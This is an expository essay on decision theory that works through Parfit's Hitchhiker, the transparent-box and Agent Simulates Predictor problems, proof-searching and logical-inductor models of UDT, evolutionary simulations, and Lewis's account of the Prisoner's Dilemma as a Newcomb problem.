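Parfit considered the objection that the hitchhiker could decide in the desert to keep his promise, since that decision would get him home. Parfit replied that nobody can decide to do what they know they won't do. The hitchhiker could decide to pay only if he believed that he would sometimes act against his own interests, and Parfit stipulated that the hitchhiker would believe this only if it were true.

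That stipulation matters because a driver who can only detect lies would give a ride to somebody who sincerely but wrongly expected to pay. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, argues that transparency should mean being reliably predictable, and that earlier definitions in terms of an agent's beliefs, dispositions or intentions all fail. On this reading, the driver has to be right about what the agent will do, not just about whether the agent is sincere.

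Later writers raised the stakes. In Yudkowsky's post *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, the hitchhiker is dying of thirst, the fare is $100, and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading facial expressions. A reference entry called *Parfit's Hitchhiker* sets the fare at $1,000. It also has the driver ask follow-up questions, such as whether the agent has really thought through what it will do, which makes honest self-deception harder. Yudkowsky and Soares count death as a loss of $1,000,000 and let the driver detect lies with 99% accuracy. The possible results are then:

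| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The driver gives the ride and the agent pays | −$1,000 |
| The driver gives the ride and the agent refuses to pay | $0 |
| The driver drives off | −$1,000,000 |

### What each agent does in the city

A CDT agent that has reached the city compares losing $1,000 with losing nothing. Nothing it does now can put it back in the desert, so it refuses to pay. An EDT agent also refuses. It already knows it is in the city, so paying would give it no further evidence that it was rescued and would leave it $1,000 poorer.

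Yudkowsky and Soares assume that both agents are clever enough to work this out while still in the desert. Neither can then honestly say it will pay, so the driver almost always leaves them there.

An FDT agent reasons about the output of the function that the driver is modelling. If that function returned "refuse" for an agent in the city, the driver would very likely have foreseen this and driven off. With a 99% accurate driver, the agent values refusing at −$990,000 and paying at −$10,990, so it pays. The driver can follow this reasoning and almost always gives the agent the ride. A UDT agent reaches the same result by comparing policies in advance. According to the entry on the problem, its best policy assigns "pay the driver $1,000" to the observation of being in the city, and arriving there doesn't change the calculation.

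All of these agents can see that they have had the ride. The CDT and EDT agents use that fact to choose their best reply, which is always to refuse to pay. So "see whether the driver gives the ride, then choose the best reply" is the same strategy as "refuse if the driver gives the ride." It would earn the best payoff in the table, $0, but only if the driver gave the ride by mistake.

### How accurate the driver has to be

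Let V be the value of the ride ($1,000,000), c the fare ($1,000), and q the probability that the driver correctly predicts whether the hitchhiker will pay. A hitchhiker who would pay loses the fare if the driver is right and dies if she is wrong. One who would refuse dies if she is right and loses nothing if she is wrong.

average for payers = q × (−c) + (1 − q) × (−V)

average for refusers = q × (−V) + (1 − q) × 0 = −qV

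Paying is the better policy when the first average is higher than the second. Collecting the terms in q gives q(2V − c) > V, and so

q > V/(2V − c) = 1,000,000/1,999,000 ≈ 0.50025

| Accuracy q | Average for payers | Average for refusers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −$500,500 | −$500,000 |
| 0.50025 | −$500,250 | −$500,250 |
| 0.7 | −$300,700 | −$700,000 |
| 0.99 | −$10,990 | −$990,000 |
| 1 | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |

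Topper introduces the 70% driver to show that the argument doesn't need an extraordinary judge of character. When the driver is 99% accurate, payers lose $10,990 on average. The 1% chance that she wrongly abandons them accounts for $10,000 of this, and the fare for only $990.

The threshold is close to one half because the fare is tiny compared with the value of a life. Parfit's original hitchhiker faces only an uncomfortable night. Suppose he would pay up to $300 to avoid it and has promised the driver $200. The formula gives 300/(600 − 200) = 0.75, so he would do better as a non-payer if the driver judged people correctly 70% of the time.

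A driver may also be better at recognising one kind of person than the other, or may be kind enough to rescue most people regardless. Paying is the better policy if the extra chance of a ride, multiplied by V, exceeds the expected fare. For example, if a driver rescues 90% of payers and 80% of refusers, payers are 10 percentage points more likely to get a ride. That is worth $100,000, and their expected fare is $900. Payers average −$100,900, and refusers average −$200,000.

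### Why this is the transparent-box problem again

In the transparent-box problem under the full-box rule, the predictor fills the box if it predicts the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing a full box. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, the driver gives the ride if she predicts the agent would pay $1,000 after reaching the city. Reaching the city therefore corresponds to seeing a full box, and paying corresponds to one-boxing.

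The payoffs also correspond exactly. Subtracting $1,001,000 from the winnings of match (one-box if the box is full, two-box if it is empty) and from those of always two-boxing gives the hitchhiker's payoffs.

| Strategy and forecast | Probability | Winnings | Minus $1,001,000 | Same result in the desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match, correct forecast | q | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 | A payer gets the ride and pays |
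| Match, wrong forecast | 1 − q | $1,000 | −$1,000,000 | A payer dies in the desert |
| Always two-box, correct forecast | q | $1,000 | −$1,000,000 | A refuser dies in the desert |
| Always two-box, wrong forecast | 1 − q | $1,001,000 | $0 | A refuser gets a free ride |

Subtracting the same amount from every outcome can't change which strategy is better, or by how much. At 99% accuracy, match averages $990,010 and always two-boxing averages $11,000. Subtracting $1,001,000 from each gives −$10,990, the average for payers, and −$990,000, the average for refusers. Greene calls such cases "open Newcomb problems" because they are identical to a version of Newcomb's problem in which someone has already opened the million-dollar box.

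The other two strategies, always one-boxing and mismatch, have no counterpart in Parfit's Hitchhiker. Under both, the agent leaves the $1,000 behind when the box is empty. To copy them, a hitchhiker would have to pay the driver $1,000 after she had driven off, and an abandoned hitchhiker doesn't have that choice.

This makes the hitchhiker's position simpler than an agent's with transparent boxes. A matching agent does badly if the predictor's rule depends on how the agent would react to an empty box. The driver has only one reaction to predict, so an agent that plans to pay in the city needn't worry about which prediction rule she uses.

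It also explains why the threshold is 0.50025 here and 0.5005 in the opaque problem. A one-boxer facing an opaque box gives up the $1,000 whether or not the box is full, but a payer gives up $1,000 only if the driver gives it the ride, which happens about half the time when her accuracy is near one half.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many people nevertheless want to pay the driver and take both transparent boxes. They suggest that one story draws attention to a pile of money and the other to death in a desert. They also mention that refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life.

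That second difference can change the payoffs as well as the framing. If cheating a rescuer would bother the agent more than losing $1,000, refusing is worth less than −$1,000 to it, and even a CDT agent will pay. The proof applies to agents that care only about survival and money. The entry on *Parfit's Hitchhiker* restricts the problem in the same way by asking readers who would pay out of honesty whether they would still survive if they were ideal selfish agents.

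### What does a perfect driver predict?

The driver's decision is supposed to depend on what the agent would do in the city. But a driver who never makes mistakes never takes a refuser there, so a refuser could never be in the city with her. As Chris Leong's post *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* explains, anything follows from a contradiction in standard logic, so from the assumption that a refuser is in the city with a perfect driver, one could prove both that the refuser pays and that it doesn't.

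Allowing a small chance of error removes the contradiction. Leong imagines a driver who draws a number from 1 to 10,000. She rescues everybody if the number is 1 and predicts perfectly otherwise. Even if she draws 120, it makes sense to ask what a refuser would have done in the city if the driver had drawn 1. One could treat a perfect driver as if she had the same small chance of error. Leong objects that an agent might reasonably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from an almost perfect one. The stakes hardly change, though, since a refuser who meets Leong's driver still averages −$999,900.

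Leong also considers a driver who asks whether it would be logically coherent for the agent to be in the city. But a refuser would then be committed to not paying in a situation that can't exist, and it isn't clear what such a commitment means. The driver also couldn't easily distinguish one impossible situation from another, since every statement is true in all of them.

Leong's solution separates a situation from the information that represents it. The agent receives a series of observations: the rules of the problem, then "I am in the desert," then "I am in the city." One algorithm converts the observations into a label for a model of the world. A second algorithm, which makes the agent's decisions, converts the label into an act. A refuser's second algorithm returns "don't pay" when it receives the label for the city, even though no consistent world contains that agent in the city. Similarly,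 a chess program can return a move for a position that no legal game could reach. The driver can forecast the refuser's output.

The driver is therefore evaluating a rule that takes inputs and returns acts. "Refuse if the driver gives the ride" is a definite rule, even if a driver who predicts perfectly ensures that the agent never uses it. Leong later realised that UDT already does something very similar, because its mappings include acts for observations that the agent could never consistently make.

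This settles what the driver predicts, but it doesn't provide a general method for reasoning about impossibilities. Leong acknowledges that it gives little guidance on how to suppose, for instance, that a particular digit of pi were different. Schwarz makes a similar objection to FDT, which also lacks such a method. This matters little for the hitchhiker, because the problem specifies how the driver responds to payers and refusers.

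### Binding oneself beforehand

A CDT agent can still escape if it can bind itself to pay before the driver decides, because a binding promise would then cause her to give the ride. With a 99% accurate driver, binding would raise the agent's average from −$990,000 to −$10,990, so CDT recommends it as long as it costs less than the difference of $979,010.

One method is the escrow arrangement from the transparent-box problem. If refusing to pay would cost the agent a $1,001 deposit, paying becomes its best reply to having received the ride. An agent that picks its best reply after seeing the driver's response can survive if it has arranged for that reply to be paying.

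Someone dying in a desert is unlikely to have access to an escrow service, and the story stipulates that the driver can't enforce the promise. The agent's remaining option is to change itself. As Parfit pointed out in reply to the earlier objection, resolving to pay isn't enough if the agent knows it will abandon the resolution.

Parfit thought that people could often change their dispositions over time, for example by developing habits. Under the Self-interest Theory, they should do so when it would benefit them. If they can become trustworthy while still believing the theory, they should. If they could never bring themselves to do what they believed was irrational, the theory implies that they should try to believe a different theory instead. Some people may be unable to change either their dispositions or their beliefs, and they have no remedy. Under the Self-interest Theory, paying is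 still irrational, even though it was rational to become someone who would pay.

Changes like these take time, so they mainly help agents that see the problem coming. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes students who defended one-boxing because committing to it would make a full box likely. He finds this argument most convincing if the agent knows in advance that it will face the problem. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a CDT agent that could rewrite itself and expected to meet such drivers would soon modify itself to pay them. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) adds that both causal and evidential agents would, if they had the option, choose to imitate an agent following his theory in a large class of problems. An EDT agent still in the desert doesn't yet know whether it will get the ride, so binding itself would be good news.

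A CDT agent also has to bind itself before the driver makes her forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares note that such an agent would rewrite itself to handle future problems differently but would keep using CDT in any Newcomb-like problem already under way. Suppose the driver formed her opinion of the agent from a conversation last week and will act on it today. The CDT agent can't change that opinion by binding itself now, so it would see only a chance of losing $1,000 and would decline. An FDT agent would still pay in the city, provided last week's forecast was based on a good enough model of how it decides.

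Yudkowsky and Soares consider it a defect in CDT that its followers need to make special arrangements, which can take resources and foresight. Topper describes FDT as providing "costless commitment," because an agent following it does what it would have wanted to bind itself to do. How well this works depends on how accurately the driver can predict that the agent will pay. Some causal decision theorists don't consider the need for special arrangements a defect. They accept that an agent can be rational both in binding itself beforehand and in wishing to refuse afterwards.

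Other philosophers have tried to build commitment into the theory of rational choice without adopting FDT. Greene discusses David Gauthier's "constrained maximization" and Edward McClennen's "resolute choice," and proposes his own theory, "inceptive maximization." Under this theory, an agent follows the plan that would have had the highest expected value at the beginning, rather than choosing the act with the highest expected value now. In the desert, planning to pay has the higher expected value, so the agent pays when it reaches the city.

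### A simulation of payers and refusers

Topper tested the two approaches with a computer model of evolution rather than by philosophical argument. The model uses the transparent-box problem, which Topper invites readers to think of as Parfit's Hitchhiker. The simulation begins with 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half following FDT. Each plays 100 rounds per generation against a predictor that is 99% accurate. The large reward is 10,000 units and the small one is 1,000.

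After each generation, the program copies 1% of the agents, choosing high earners more often, and removes 1%, choosing low earners more often. It also reassigns 0.1% of the agents to a random type, which acts as mutation.

An FDT agent earns an average of 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910 per round, while a CDT agent averages 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100. FDT agents spread so quickly that starting with only CDT agents did not change how Topper's population looked after 200 generations.

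Topper then ran the model six times for 500 generations with random rewards and a random accuracy between 0.5 and 1. FDT quickly took over in three of the runs, where the lowest accuracy was 0.689. This is roughly what the threshold formula predicts. FDT agents one-box only if the accuracy is above H/(2H − L), where H is the large reward and L is the small one. Otherwise, they take both boxes too, and neither type has an advantage. If the two rewards are independent random draws, with the larger one as H, the accuracy is above the threshold about 61% of the time.

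The simulation shows how fast a difference in earnings can change a population, but the difference itself follows from the payoffs. An agent that paid drivers automatically, without any theory, would earn exactly as much as an FDT agent and spread just as well, so the simulation can't separate the effect of the theory from the effect of a habit of paying. The CDT agents in the simulation also have no opportunity to bind themselves to pay.

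The model also doesn't include refusers that look like payers. A mutant that always fooled the predictor would earn 11,000 per round, more than either type. Topper mentions the hypothesis that human intelligence evolved partly through competition to detect and conceal lies, but in the model the predictor's accuracy is fixed during each run.

In a second set of simulations, agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they defect. Each agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperated when the signal indicated another FDT agent and defected otherwise. In the first generation they averaged 6.8 points, against 6.1 for CDT agents, which always defected, and 3.1 for agents that always cooperated. FDT took over when the signal was at least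 about 65% accurate. At 60% or below, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents.

Topper acknowledges that it is odd for these agents to respond to the signal alone. Even in a population made up entirely of FDT agents, they would defect whenever the signal wrongly indicated another type.

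## What goes wrong when the agent works out the prediction first and then chooses?

An agent can learn the predictor's response by looking into a transparent box or by arriving in the city. A sufficiently powerful agent might also calculate it without seeing anything. In April 2010, Gary Drescher, who devised the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, proposed Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem about such an agent. The agent ends up with $1,000, although one with less computing power could have gotten $1,000,000.

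### Drescher's problem

The boxes and payoffs are the same as in the original problem, and the second box is opaque. The predictor knows which decision theory the agent follows and how much computing power the agent has. It predicts from this high-level understanding, without simulating the agent in detail. The agent follows UDT and can simulate the predictor completely.

Once the agent runs this simulation and learns whether the opaque box is full, it no longer treats the contents as depending on its choice. Two-boxing is then worth $1,000 more whatever the simulation showed, so the agent takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does in the standard problem.

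The predictor can foresee from its general knowledge of the agent that the agent will work out the forecast and then take both boxes, whatever the forecast is. It therefore leaves the second box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent collects $1,000.

The agent simulates the predictor's reasoning in full, but the predictor never simulates the agent's. It only needs to know that the agent would make the same choice whatever the simulation's result. So the two don't get stuck simulating each other, as happened when Marion tried to out-predict her predictor.

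The problem is consistent, since the predictor forecasts two-boxing and the agent two-boxes. Some readers thought it contradicted itself because the predictor treats the prediction as depending on the agent's choice, while the agent does not. The agent's reasoning leaves out the fact that the predictor based its forecast on how the agent reasons.

### Why this troubles UDT

Extra computing power usually can't hurt an agent, which can always ignore what it has calculated, but it hurts here because the predictor expects the agent to act on the result. If the agent could run the simulation but would reliably one-box whatever the result, the predictor would fill the box. A weaker agent that couldn't run the simulation might one-box because it reasons that the predictor understands agents of its kind, and it would also get $1,000,000.

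The result is awkward for UDT in particular because, under the full-box rule, a UDT agent one-boxes even when it can see that the box is full. It chooses its policy without taking that observation into account. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent calculates what is in the box instead of seeing it, and the usual versions of UDT have no similar rule for mathematical facts the agent has worked out. A UDT agent would therefore take the $1,000 if it proved that the $1,000,000 was there, even though it would leave the $1,000 if it saw the $1,000,000.

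### Two agents that reason by proof

Vladimir Slepnev, who worked on formal versions of UDT, restated the problem using programs that search for mathematical proofs. The agent is a program that outputs "one-box" or "two-box," and the predictor is a program that tries to prove which one the agent will output. In the discussion below *A model of UDT without proof limits*, Slepnev explained that his predictor uses a stronger formal system than the agent does. For example, the predictor can take as an axiom that the agent's system is consistent, meaning that it contains no contradictions. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the agent's system can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

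A later model on the AI research website Alignment Forum builds on Slepnev's and shows when such an agent succeeds and when it fails. It uses two standard systems of axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA) deals with the whole numbers. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC) is stronger and is the usual foundation for mathematics. One can prove in ZFC that PA is sound, meaning that everything provable in PA is true, but one can't prove in PA that ZFC is sound.

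The agent searches for a proof that one of its choices leads to $1,001,000, the best payoff. If it finds none, it tries $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It makes the choice named in the first proof it finds, and it two-boxes if every search fails.

The predictor searches for a proof that the agent one-boxes or a proof that it two-boxes, and acts on whichever it finds first. If it finds neither, it leaves the box empty.

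The model has two cases, which differ in who uses which system and how far each side can search. N is some large number.

| | Agent searches | Predictor searches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting agent | ZFC proofs up to length N | All PA proofs | One-boxes and gets $1,000,000 |
| Simulating agent | All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N | Two-boxes and gets $1,000 |

A search through all proofs may never end, so no ordinary computer could carry out the simulating agent's whole procedure. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe a similar proof-searching version of UDT that needs a "halting oracle," an imaginary device that can tell whether a search will ever succeed. They accept this because their procedure is meant to define the best policy, and nobody has to run it.

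### The lemma

Both results use the same lemma. Suppose a program has two possible outputs, and there is a short proof in ZFC that it finishes within some stated number of steps. Then there is also a short proof in ZFC that

the program gives a particular output if and only if PA proves that it does.

If PA proves that the program gives that output, then it does, because PA is sound. Conversely, if the program gives that output, it does so after finitely many steps, and writing out every step gives a proof in PA. That proof may be enormous, but the ZFC proof can still be short because it only has to show that the PA proof exists.

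### The trusting agent

The trusting agent searches only up to a fixed length, so it is certain to finish and the lemma applies to it. It can therefore prove that it one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it one-boxes. The predictor searches through PA proofs and fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. If N is large enough, the agent can prove from these facts that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000.

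The agent first searches for a proof that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. If it found one, it would two-box. The predictor would discover this by tracing the agent's program in PA and would leave the box empty, so two-boxing would actually lead to $1,000. That would also be provable in ZFC, making ZFC inconsistent. Assuming ZFC is consistent, the search therefore fails. The agent then looks for $1,000,000, finds the proof that one-boxing leads to it, and takes one box. The predictor proves this and fills the box.

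### The simulating agent

In the second case, the predictor has the limited search, so the lemma applies to the predictor. The agent can prove in PA what the predictor's response is, whatever it may be, by tracing the predictor's program from beginning to end.

If the predictor fills the box, the agent can prove that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. It looks for a proof of that outcome first, so it takes both boxes. If the predictor leaves the box empty, the agent finds no proof that any action leads to $1,001,000 or $1,000,000. It then proves that two-boxing leads to $1,000 and again takes both boxes.

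The predictor can work through both possibilities in a short ZFC proof. It concludes that the agent two-boxes, so it leaves the box empty. This restates Drescher's argument as a theorem about particular programs.

### Which assumption makes the difference?

The trusting agent succeeds because it can prove that the predictor's system is sound, which lets it connect its own choice to the prediction without first working out the prediction. The simulating agent can't prove that ZFC is sound, so it can't rule out that the predictor has "proved" something false about the agent.

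However, the two cases also differ in how far each side can search, and trust wouldn't be enough for an agent with an unlimited search. Suppose an agent could search every ZFC proof while the predictor could search only PA proofs up to length N. The agent could prove that the predictor's system was sound, but it could also trace the predictor's program and prove what the predictor's response was. It would then two-box for the same reason as the simulating agent. The predictor would leave the box empty whether it proved that the agent would two-box or found no proof at all. To get the $1,000,000, such an agent has to trust the predictor's reasoning and also choose before working out the response.

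Proof-searching agents can also be misled by "spurious" proofs. *A model of UDT without proof limits* gives the example of an agent that receives 5 if it outputs 1 and 10 if it outputs 2. If the agent finds a proof that outputting 2 leads to 0, it outputs 1. The statement "the agent outputs 2" is then false, and a false statement implies anything, so the proof was valid. The agent gets 5 instead of 10 without having made a logical error.

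The post proposes that the agent keep searching for proofs after it finds one about a payoff. If it then proves that it won't take a certain action, it takes that action. A short spurious proof would lead the agent to do what its own system proved it wouldn't do, so if the system is sound, no such proof exists. This remedy works for simple problems, including the standard Newcomb's problem, but according to the discussion below the post, this agent still fails at Agent Simulates Predictor.

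### A game in which the weaker player wins

The same weakness can cost an agent money when it bargains. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

A human plays against a UDT agent that can simulate the human perfectly. If the human writes n, the agent's best reply is 10 − n, since a higher number would give both players nothing and a lower one would give the agent less.

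| Human writes | Agent's best reply | Human gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 7 | 3 | $7 | $3 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| 10 | Any number | $10 if the agent writes 0, otherwise $0 | $0 |

The human can safely write 9 without understanding UDT in detail, knowing only that the agent will predict the number and choose the best response to it. The agent predicts the 9 and writes 1. Writing 10 would be risky because the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to prefer 0. Soares and Fallenstein compare the human's position to a "first mover advantage." The players write their numbers independently, but the human's number works like a commitment because the agent treats it as fixed.

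Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to a 2011 work by Slepnev, but this may be mistaken. One respondent in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, a LessWrong discussion, couldn't find the game in that work and believed they had been the first to raise it as a difficulty for UDT. The same respondent thought Drescher had distilled Agent Simulates Predictor from this sort of bargaining problem. Drescher credited earlier discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma by Wei Dai and others.

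It is debatable whether the agent makes a mistake. If the human would have written 9 against any opponent, nobody could get more than $1 from this human, and writing 1 is correct. Critics of Agent Simulates Predictor similarly argue that if nothing about the agent could have changed the predictor's response, the predictor might as well be a rock with "two-box" written on it. But the human in the story chose 9 because of how the agent would respond. The same reasoning would lead the human to write 5 against an opponent known to refuse unequal splits.

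The agent could instead adopt a policy of writing 5 if it predicts that its opponent will write 5 or less, and 10 otherwise. If a share s of opponents would foresee this and write 5, while the rest write 9 regardless, the agent would average 5s dollars. If it always made its best reply to the prediction, it would get $1 each time, because opponents who understood this would write 9, as would the rest. Refusing unequal splits is therefore better if s is above 1/5.

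The human's plan also depends on the other player giving way. If two players each expect the other to simulate them and accept what is left, both write 9 and neither gets anything.

### Choosing not to know

If the agent knows that computing the prediction will lead it to two-box, it can avoid the problem by deciding in advance to choose without computing it. A predictor that understands the agent well enough will foresee this and fill the box.

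An agent that declines to compute the prediction resembles the EDT agent in Schwarz's exercise, which pays £100,000 to stop the predictor from revealing what is in the box. But the EDT agent only has to keep someone else quiet, while this agent has to refrain from a calculation it could do at any time. The temptation persists because, once the predictor has filled the box, working out the forecast and taking both boxes gets the agent an extra $1,000. If the agent would give in, the predictor can foresee that too. Declining to compute therefore requires the same kind of commitment as leaving $1,000 in a transparent box.

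The agent could also do the calculation and ignore the result. Either way, the difficulty is finding a general theory of when the agent should do this. Slepnev wrote that the existing formal versions of UDT included no concept of "stop thinking." A programmer could add a special rule for Agent Simulates Predictor, but the agent would then depend on the programmer having recognised the problem in advance.

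Deciding when to stop can take too long. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's program for N steps and assumes the agent will two-box if it hasn't finished by then. An agent that quickly one-boxes gets $1,000,000, but one that looks for a proof that it should one-box may run out of time.

If N is a large random number, the predictor's program needs about log₂ N bits to specify N. A proof about what the predictor will do has to contain that program, so the proof must be at least as long. Checking every proof up to that length takes at least about 2^(log₂ N) = N steps, by which time the predictor has given up. If N is large but has a short description, such as a tower of exponents, the proof can be much shorter, and an agent that tracks its own running time can find it and one-box before the limit.

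### Is two-boxing right if the agent can't trust the predictor?

One could defend the simulating agent by pointing out that it has no proof that the predictor reasons correctly. It can prove that the box is empty, but not that deciding to one-box would have led to a full box. Given what it knows, taking the $1,000 seems sensible.

The agent can prove that one-boxing leads to $0 but can't prove that it leads to $1,000,000. An agent that always one-boxes, without searching for proofs, would get the $1,000,000 from the same predictor. The simulating agent's conclusion is true of the empty box, but it doesn't show what a different way of choosing would have earned.

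The agent can't fix this by adding an axiom that the predictor's system is consistent, because the predictor in Slepnev's version already assumes that the agent's system is consistent. If each system could prove the other consistent, each could also prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem both would be inconsistent.

People usually trust a predictor for other reasons, such as its record of correct forecasts. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) considers agents and predictors that work with probabilities instead of proofs. Both use a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs for longer. It works like a betting market in which traders make money by spotting errors in the current probabilities. With enough computing time, a logical inductor learns to trust the conclusions of stronger proof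 systems, so trust is no longer the obstacle. But if the agent can run its inductor for longer than the predictor can, it can see what the predictor did. If it then simply picks the best act, it still takes both boxes, so lack of trust can't be the whole explanation.

### Does the problem reward a way of thinking?

Any decision theory would do badly if a predictor punished people for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor cares only about what the agent chooses, not how it reaches that choice. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, the person who started the discussion agreed but doubted that this defence covers Agent Simulates Predictor. If the predictor can understand only agents below some level of complexity, it could treat two agents differently because of how they compute their choices, even if they choose the same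 thing.

One respondent had defined three essentially equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT, involving single-player games, programs with access to a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. Agent Simulates Predictor doesn't fit any of them, and the respondent hadn't found a satisfactory definition of fairness for ordinary programs. Another respondent pointed out that some formal definitions of fairness do include Agent Simulates Predictor.

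The answer seems to depend on why the predictor leaves the box empty. In Drescher's story, the predictor has correctly worked out that the agent will two-box. If an agent with the same computing power would one-box anyway, and the predictor could recognise this, the agent would find the box full and be rewarded for its choice, as in Newcomb's problem. The objection is much stronger if the predictor leaves the box empty whenever it can't follow an agent's reasoning. A complicated agent that one-boxes would then get nothing, while a simple one that did the same would get $1,000,000.

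The respondent who brought up bargaining used a looser standard, by which a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. People sometimes gain by making a demand and relying on a cleverer opponent to accept it. An agent that expects to bargain would need a way to deal with this tactic even if the problem failed every formal test of fairness.

### Does repetition help?

A third respondent in the fairness discussion imagined a long series of these problems in which both sides know what happened in all the earlier ones. The predictor uses a logical inductor to learn from them. If the agent follows a consistent policy, the predictor eventually learns to forecast it, whatever the agent's program looks like. On this view, the problem is fair because only the policy matters in the long run.

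Repetition also gives the agent a straightforward reason to one-box. Suppose the predictor fills the box in each round if the agent one-boxed in the round before. Taking one box now costs $1,000 and puts $1,000,000 in the box next time. One-boxing is worthwhile if the agent gives the next round more than 1/1,000 of the weight it gives this one. But a CDT agent would accept this argument too, since one-boxing now causes the box to be full in the next round. Drescher's agent doesn't have this reason to one-box because it plays only once.

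The argument can also fail if everyone knows which round is the last. A predictor that reasons ahead will see that the agent has no future reward to protect in the final round, and will leave the box empty. The agent then has nothing to gain by one-boxing in the round before, so the predictor leaves the box empty then as well. The same reasoning can continue back to the first round. (It doesn't apply to the predictor that just copies the agent's last choice, because one-boxing in the second-to-last round still fills the final box.)

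An agent might instead practise before the real problem starts. It could work through smaller, similar problems in its head, learn that predictable agents do better, and settle on one-boxing early enough for the predictor to see it. The agent wouldn't need to face real problems repeatedly, but it would have to recognise which practice problems were relevantly similar and reach the right conclusion before working out the predictor's response.

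### Choosing a policy before the prediction is known

abramdemski's solution is for the agent to choose its policy at an early stage of its calculations and to follow that policy when it knows more. The agent plans to run its logical inductor for n stages. It first stops at a much earlier stage, f(n), such as log n. Leaving out some technical details, it then chooses the policy

π\* = the π that maximises E_f(n)[U | policy = π]

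where U is its payoff and E_f(n) is the average expected at stage f(n). A policy here is a program that takes the agent's later probabilities as input and returns an act. The agent runs the inductor up to stage n and does what π\* tells it to do with the result. This is the same idea as choosing a mapping from observations to acts, except that the "observation" is now whatever the agent has managed to calculate.

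The predictor can run its own inductor only up to stage g(n), which is earlier than n. If f(n) is sufficiently small compared with g(n), the predictor can reproduce the agent's choice of policy. The agent doesn't know the prediction when it makes this choice, but it can see that one-boxing policies tend to go with full boxes, so it picks a one-boxing policy. It still one-boxes when it later learns the prediction.

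As with transparent boxes, a cut-off rewards an agent that chooses partly at random. If the predictor fills the box whenever the agent's probability of one-boxing is at least 95%, the agent does best by one-boxing with a probability just above 95%. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to that probability, one-boxing every time is best.

abramdemski calls the method a "dirty trick," because it works only if f is chosen well. If the agent picks its policy too late, it already knows the prediction and will two-box. If it picks too early, its beliefs may be too crude to identify a good policy. With logarithms to base 10, for example, an agent planning to run for a million stages would choose its policy at stage 6. The theoretical results guarantee good behaviour only as n becomes very large, and they don't tell the agent which f to use in a particular case.

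The agent also has to choose before it receives the information that would change its mind, and this may be impossible. abramdemski imagines an agent whose creator will run it only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting flowers lowers the agent's utility, but never existing would be worse. If the agent can choose its policy before it knows whether it exists, it will choose to plant them. But an agent that starts out with axioms about itself, or with data from its senses, may be able to infer immediately that it exists, and it would then see no reason to plant flowers.

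In an earlier proposal, UDT2, the agent was supposed to choose its policy while ignoring everything it had calculated, but abramdemski notes that the proposal had no precise definition. Complete ignorance of mathematics would also make it hard to tell a good policy from a bad one. In the comments on the post, Richard Ngo suggested adding an intermediate stage in which the agent decides how to use its later calculations. Martín Soto replied that more stages protect better against learning the wrong thing too soon, but also give crude early beliefs more chances to cause bad decisions. Soto argued that no general solution exists, because an agent would already have to know which information it was better off without.

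## What happens when both sides condition on each other?

In Newcomb's problem, only the agent has anything to win, and the predictor follows a fixed rule. If the predictor also had payoffs and could choose its rule, the problem would become a game between two players, each trying to make its move depend on the other's. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

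### The Prisoner's Dilemma as two Newcomb problems

David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, described the Prisoners' Dilemma using Newcomb's boxes. Two prisoners in separate cells each have a transparent box containing $1,000 and can take the money or leave it. If one prisoner leaves the money, the other receives an opaque box containing $1,000,000. Taking the $1,000 counts as defecting and leaving it as cooperating.

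| | The other leaves the $1,000 | The other takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| You leave the $1,000 | You get $1,000,000; the other gets $1,000,000 | You get $0; the other gets $1,001,000 |
| You take the $1,000 | You get $1,001,000; the other gets $0 | You get $1,000; the other gets $1,000 |

As either prisoner, your winnings are the same as in the table for Newcomb's problem, and nothing you do now affects whether you get the million. The only difference is that the million depends on what the other prisoner does instead of on a prediction of what you will do.

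Lewis argued that this difference is superficial. The forecast in Newcomb's problem doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a forecast if the million depends on some process from which an observer could have predicted the choice. The best such process would be to put a replica of you in a replica of your situation and see what it does. Replicas can be good or bad, and the easiest one to find is another person facing the same decision, such as your fellow prisoner.

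Even a bad replica is enough, because the threshold is the same as in the opaque-box problem. The probability that the prisoners choose alike, averaged over the case where you take the $1,000 and the case where you leave it, only has to exceed 0.5005.

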